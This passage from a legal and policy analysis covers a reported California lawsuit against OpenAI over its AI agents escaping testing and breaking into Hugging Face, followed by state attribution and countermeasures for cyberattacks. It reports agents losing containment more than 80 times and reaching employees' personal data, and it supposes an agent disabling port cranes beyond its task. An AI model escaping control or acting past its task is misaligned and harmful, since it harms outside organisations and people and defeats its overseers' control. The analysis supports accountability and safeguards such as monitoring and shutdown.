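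Neither claim requires the state to prove that anyone wanted to attack Hugging Face. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a company can be liable for statements likely to mislead people, even if it didn't mean to. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with the rights of the public, and California courts have asked whether the defendant knew about the hazard it created. The most important evidence is therefore likely to be OpenAI's internal warnings, test results and risk assessments, not the traces its agents left on Hugging Face's servers.

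The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If staff saw the signs and carried on, the state has good evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger. Missing them would suggest poor monitoring, and the state would then need other evidence of what the company knew.

The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though that figure doesn't show how many outsiders the agents harmed. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses. If the state can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the problem affected only one company.

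OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also said it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

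OpenAI is not alone. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, after a mistake left the models connected to the internet. That may be a good argument for industry-wide rules, but it is a weaker defence in court, because OpenAI could have foreseen a danger that every lab has identified.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September, a month after a coalition including Pennsylvania's Attorney General demanded more information. According to the complaint, OpenAI sent mostly public material and redacted messages. A lawsuit gives the state a stronger way to get the rest, because a judge can order OpenAI to produce documents and penalise it for refusing.

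California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). Penalties for 80 violations would total $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but the total would be substantial if the court counted a violation for every user who saw a misleading statement. The order to change practices may matter most to the public, since it could require better isolation and monitoring before the next test.

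Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards, what risks they considered and how they planned to contain the model. Such a record can help a company show that it took reasonable care, but it can also show a court that the company knew about the danger and went ahead.

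## What states can do against other states

In the Rotterdam case, a prosecutor could charge the contractor's employee but could not try the foreign state behind the ministry. To hold that state responsible, a government has to show that the attack legally counts as the state's own act and breached an obligation under international law.

The claim can fail even if everybody knows who did it, because states disagree about whether spying is unlawful. The Stimson Center notes that many governments in the Global South consider cyber espionage a breach of international law, while some Western states are more permissive. If the ministry's own officers had copied the freight company's database, the Netherlands might still have no agreed legal claim. Its claim would be much stronger if they had shut down the port.

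### When an attack counts as a state's own

The main rules come from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which completed them in 2001. They aren't a treaty, but courts and governments treat the rules on attribution as binding custom. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) explains how these rules apply to cyber operations. It was written by two Chinese and two European lawyers, who disagree on several points.

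Under Article 4, a state is responsible for what its organs do, including its army, police and intelligence services. A group with no official status also counts as an organ if it depends completely on the state and has no real autonomy. Article 5 adds people and companies that the state's law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm hired to run part of the national cyber defence. Article 8 covers anyone else who acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

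Lawyers disagree most about how much control Article 8 requires. In 1986, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered whether the United States was responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels it had financed and trained to fight Nicaragua's government. The court held that support wasn't enough, and that the United States would be responsible only if it had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses happened.

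In 1999, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test called "overall control". A state meets it by supporting an organised armed group and helping to plan its activities, even if the state doesn't direct each operation. The ICJ rejected this test for state responsibility in 2007, and most lawyers still follow the ICJ. Chen and colleagues accept that overall control may suit cyber operations better, because states often work through proxies they can disown, but they think it is too early to call the test law. The test might not help much, since many hacker groups are too loosely organised to qualify.

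In the Rotterdam case, the answer depends on what the ministry did.

| The ministry's role | Is the attack legally the state's? |
|---|---|
| It bought the data without asking where it came from | No |
| It gave the contractor money and tools, but had no part in planning attacks | No |
| It financed the contractor and helped plan its campaign, but didn't control this attack | Not under effective control; possibly under overall control |
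| It told the contractor to copy this company's database | Yes, under Article 8 |
| It supervised the attack throughout and could have stopped it | Yes, under Article 8 |
| It gave the contractor legal authority to collect intelligence for the state, and the attack was part of that work | Probably, under Article 5 |
| Its government later publicly adopted the attack as its own | Yes, under Article 11 |

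Anthropic's description of the group behind GTG-1002 as "state-sponsored" is not a legal finding. A state may sponsor a group by providing only money or tools, and the group's attack would then not be the state's own act.

### Officers, contractors and AI agents

If an intelligence officer uses an AI agent to attack a port, the state is responsible just as if the officer had typed every command. This holds even if the officer disobeyed orders, because Article 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers officials who exceed their authority while acting in an official capacity. The state would not be responsible if the officer used the agent privately, for example to steal cryptocurrency. Investigators therefore have to establish which state employed the officer and whether the officer acted in an official capacity, but they don't have to show that anyone ordered the attack.

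When the attacker is a contractor or a student group, states usually need evidence of an order or of control. In the GTG-10007 case, a message from an official assigning the undergraduates their targets would be far better evidence than the documents they collected.

An agent may also do something nobody asked for. Suppose an agent told to copy a port's shipping records also disables the cranes. If an intelligence officer deployed it, the damage is very probably attributable to the state, because the officer was doing official work. If a contractor deployed it on a ministry's instructions, lawyers would ask whether the damage was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. A ministry that asked only for records and didn't control the operation might not be responsible for the damage. States therefore have a legal incentive to have contractors deploy their riskiest agents.

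Even if the damage is attributable to the state, it may not be a breach, because some obligations depend on what officials knew or intended. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues for judging such cases by their effects and what was reasonably foreseeable. This approach is sensible for AI agents because an officer can know that an agent might leave its target without knowing which machine it will enter next.

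Foreseeability can be hard to judge too. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) describes a workshop where legal and military experts thought the effects of malware that rewrites itself could be hard to predict. They concluded that existing law still applies, because AI changes the scale of cyber operations more than their nature. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law* also finds no new core legal issues, but warns that autonomy makes violations more likely. Now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, a state would struggle to argue that an agent's escape was unforeseeable.

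### The duty to act against attacks from one's territory

A state may also be responsible for failing to stop somebody else's attack. In 1949, the ICJ held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Many governments believe this duty of "due diligence" applies to cyberattacks. If the Netherlands showed Finland that a server in Finland was being used to attack a Dutch port, Finland would have to take reasonable steps to stop the attack. If it didn't, it would be responsible for that failure but not for the attack itself.

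Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands accept such a duty. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have questioned whether it is binding for cyber operations. A group of UN experts included a similar rule in its 2015 report, but only as a voluntary norm. The European members of Chen and colleagues' group think a state must at least stop an ongoing unlawful operation that starts in its territory or passes through it.

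Investigators who can't prove who directed the contractor could instead rely on this duty if the contractor's government knew about a sufficiently serious attack and could have stopped it. But if that government wants to protect the contractor, it can claim that the evidence was too vague, so a request for help should identify the machine and the times of the attack.

### What evidence a state needs

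International law sets no single standard of proof for blaming a state. International courts have used several, from evidence that creates a presumption to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. The International Court of Justice has demanded "fully conclusive" evidence for exceptionally grave accusations. Outside court, a common view, shared by the Netherlands, is that a more severe response needs better evidence.

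Governments describe the standard for attribution only in general terms. Germany wants "a sufficient level of confidence" and the Czech Republic "a sufficient degree of certainty". Estonia asks for reasonable rather than absolute certainty. Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard. An analyst could not determine from any of these positions whether 80% confidence is enough.

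The UN experts' 2015 report sets out a voluntary norm that states should consider all relevant information when judging an incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution and its consequences. The report also says that accusations against states should be substantiated, and that an attack's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

Governments don't have to publish their evidence when they blame another state for an attack. Britain, France, Germany and the United States have said that international law imposes no such duty, and Chen and colleagues found no state that considered publication legally required. Russia argues that states should not publicly blame another state without supplying technical evidence, but it does not present this as a legal duty.

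Secrecy can make a correct accusation less convincing. In December 2014, less than a month after the attack on Sony Pictures, the FBI blamed North Korea but explained its reasons only briefly. Several security researchers doubted the accusation. In 2018, US prosecutors published a 179-page complaint against a North Korean programmer, with email accounts and other details that outsiders could examine. A government that can't reveal its best source at first may still be able to publish ordinary records later.

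Chen and colleagues disagree among themselves about what happens when the evidence is weak or unlawfully obtained. The European members of the group say a state that responds on its own authority does so at its own risk, because its response may be unlawful if it blames the wrong state. The Chinese members want the state to meet a minimum standard of evidence before it responds. They also think a state shouldn't rely on evidence it obtained by unlawfully hacking another country's computers. The European members would let the state use that evidence but hold it responsible for the hacking. An absolute ban on using such evidence would be hard to defend if the evidence were the only way to discover that an accusation was false.

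### Private messages and public statements

A government can raise an attack privately without meeting any legal standard. In September 2016, President Obama told President Putin in person to stop Russia's interference in the US election. A private warning lets the other side stop without publicly backing down, and the government giving it needn't reveal any evidence. It is hard to tell whether Obama's warning worked. Stolen emails kept appearing until the election, but hackers had taken many of them months earlier.

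The US government publicly blamed Russia on 7 October 2016. A public accusation informs victims and voters, and a state can make one even if no international law was broken. But the accusation can't justify countermeasures by itself, because it is a political judgement rather than a legal finding. A mistaken accusation may not be unlawful, but it can damage the accused state's reputation and the accuser's credibility.

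### Joint attribution

Allies often accuse a state jointly, which makes it harder for that state to retaliate against one of them, but they have to agree on the wording. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, described a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against telephone companies and other networks around the world.

The agencies named three Chinese companies that they said supplied products and services to units of China's army and its Ministry of State Security. They noted that the activity partly overlapped with what security firms call Salt Typhoon, but didn't adopt that or any other firm's label. Avoiding these labels probably made agreement easier, since agencies that had seen different victims didn't have to settle exactly which activity belonged to one cluster.

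An agency may sign a joint statement without having checked all of it. The Dutch intelligence services said they had independently confirmed part of the American findings. The hackers had reached the routers of smaller internet and hosting companies in the Netherlands.

France didn't sign, although it had publicly blamed Russia's GRU for other cyberattacks four months earlier. Governments seldom explain why they don't sign, so France's absence is weak evidence that it doubted the findings. A country may stay out because it hasn't seen the secret evidence, wants to protect trade or has no process for approving an attribution. Participants in the Stimson Center's Geneva workshop discussed whether governments are less willing to join if the attack didn't affect their own territory.

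A joint attribution may become weaker as more governments have to agree on it. In July 2021, the United States blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security for attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software. The EU, whose foreign policy statements normally need the support of every member state, said only that the activity had come from Chinese territory. That wording could describe attacks directed by the Chinese state or attacks by criminals it failed to stop.

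### Expulsion and countermeasures

Expelling diplomats is unfriendly but lawful. A government can do it at any time without giving a reason, so the law requires no proof of a cyberattack. In September 2022, Albania broke off relations with Iran over a cyberattack on the Albanian government's online services and gave Iranian embassy staff 24 hours to leave. Iran denied responsibility. Expulsion clearly signals disapproval, but it also closes a channel the two governments might need to settle the dispute.

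A countermeasure would normally be unlawful, so the conditions are much stricter. Suppose officers of a foreign intelligence service keep a Dutch port closed. The Netherlands might suspend that state's landing rights under an aviation treaty until the attack stops. It would have to meet these conditions:

- The other state is responsible for an unlawful act.
- The Netherlands has asked it to stop, given notice of the countermeasure and offered to negotiate, unless the matter is too urgent.
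- The response is proportionate, avoids force and respects basic human rights.
- Its purpose is to make the other state comply, not to punish it.
- It is reversible as far as possible and ends when the other state complies.

A countermeasure doesn't have to involve computers. The countermeasure in the airline example has an advantage over a cyber operation because the Netherlands can predict its effects and reverse it.

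Governments disagree about whether allies may take countermeasures for a victim that can't respond effectively alone. Estonia supports this, while France has said that international law doesn't allow it. Private companies can't take countermeasures for themselves. Friedman (2026) writes in *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare* that the Sony attack forced the Obama administration to decide how far a government should intervene when a foreign state attacks a private company.

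No clear public example exists of a state formally calling its response to a cyberattack a countermeasure. Governments may prefer to leave the legal basis unclear, since claiming a countermeasure means admitting that the response would otherwise be unlawful.

### Force in self-defence

A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. It must report its use of force to the UN Security Council. States agree that a cyberattack can be serious enough to count as an armed attack, but they haven't agreed how serious it must be. An attack that killed many people by disabling hospitals would probably qualify, but the theft of a customer database would not.

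There is no clear example of a state using force in response to a cyberattack alone. In May 2019, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas was using for cyberattacks, but the two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

### Covert disruption

A state can also secretly disrupt an attacker's computers. On the day of the 2018 US midterm elections, US Cyber Command cut off internet access for the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg troll factory. Secrecy protects the state's methods and may put less pressure on the other government to retaliate. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the state chose the right target.

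A secret disruption that would otherwise be unlawful still needs a legal justification, such as the right to take countermeasures. Britain has said that it isn't always obliged to give notice before taking countermeasures, since notice could reveal the capability it plans to use. Countermeasures are justified only against the state responsible for the original breach. If the attackers use a server in Finland, their own government's breach doesn't excuse a violation of Finland's rights. The responding state should normally ask Finland to shut the server down, which may be faster and safer.

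AI agents make covert operations riskier because a rival can't easily tell whether an agent malfunctioned or followed orders. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* warns that one state could mistake a stray agent for an attack on its nuclear command systems. It recommends that states promise not to use highly autonomous agents against such systems. States have good reason to promise this even if they can't verify compliance, because none would benefit from starting a nuclear crisis by accident.

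### Private firms acting for the US government

On 12 August 2026, President Trump ordered a programme in which vetted American companies can spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups' computers. The rules are in the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). Companies may propose targets, but government officials choose them. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security each appoint a director, and the two must coordinate before either approves an operation. A company needs written approval for each operation. The directors can't approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force.

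The officials therefore have to be sure of the target, but the public text doesn't specify how sure. A classified annex covers part of the process. Under the public text, officials presume that a foreign group is separate from its government unless "clear intelligence exists" that it is part of that government or "wholly operated" under its direction.

Officials need a rule like this because they can rarely prove that a criminal group has no connection to a state, but this one makes mistakes more likely when attribution is hardest. The Rotterdam contractor could be a target if analysts saw a 45% chance that a ministry ran it but had no clear intelligence. It could also be a target even if the ministry certainly directed half its work. Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that the choice of targets could escalate conflicts with states. A government will respond to the loss of its contractor's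 servers regardless of what Washington presumed about the contractor.

The United States would also find it hard to deny responsibility for a company's mistake. Each operation takes place on the government's behalf and under its supervision, which is strong evidence for attribution under Articles 5 and 8. If the company acts under governmental authority, the United States can be responsible even when the company exceeds its approval.

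The machine may belong to someone uninvolved, such as the owner of a hijacked computer or a clinic that shares a rented server with the attacker. A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits must stop, apply procedures to minimise the intrusion and notify the government. The memorandum's examples all involve American people and systems. Damage to a Finnish clinic might fall within the approved limits, and the public rules don't require anyone to tell the clinic or compensate it.

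The clinic would have few good options. The memorandum gives nobody a right to sue the US government, though Finland could make a claim against the United States under international law. The memorandum doesn't protect companies from civil lawsuits, and Crowell's *License to Hack* (2026) warns that they may have to expose their tools and staff in court. The departments may require each company to post a bond of at least $1 million, but a company would forfeit it for breaking its contract, which wouldn't necessarily compensate a victim.

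In October 2026, the US government was still finding leaders for its industry-partnered offensive cyber programme and hadn't settled how to pay or protect companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*). Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* points out that the public rules don't exclude AI agents. It recommends realistic testing, real-time monitoring, tamper-proof logs, a way to shut an agent down, and limiting agents to a narrower set of targets.

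Those safeguards would help contain an agent, but they wouldn't ensure that officials had chosen the right target. Before approving an operation, officials should have to say how likely it is that the group is criminal, how likely it is that a state directs it, and who owns each machine the operation could affect. If a machine is in a country willing to help, they should ask that country first.
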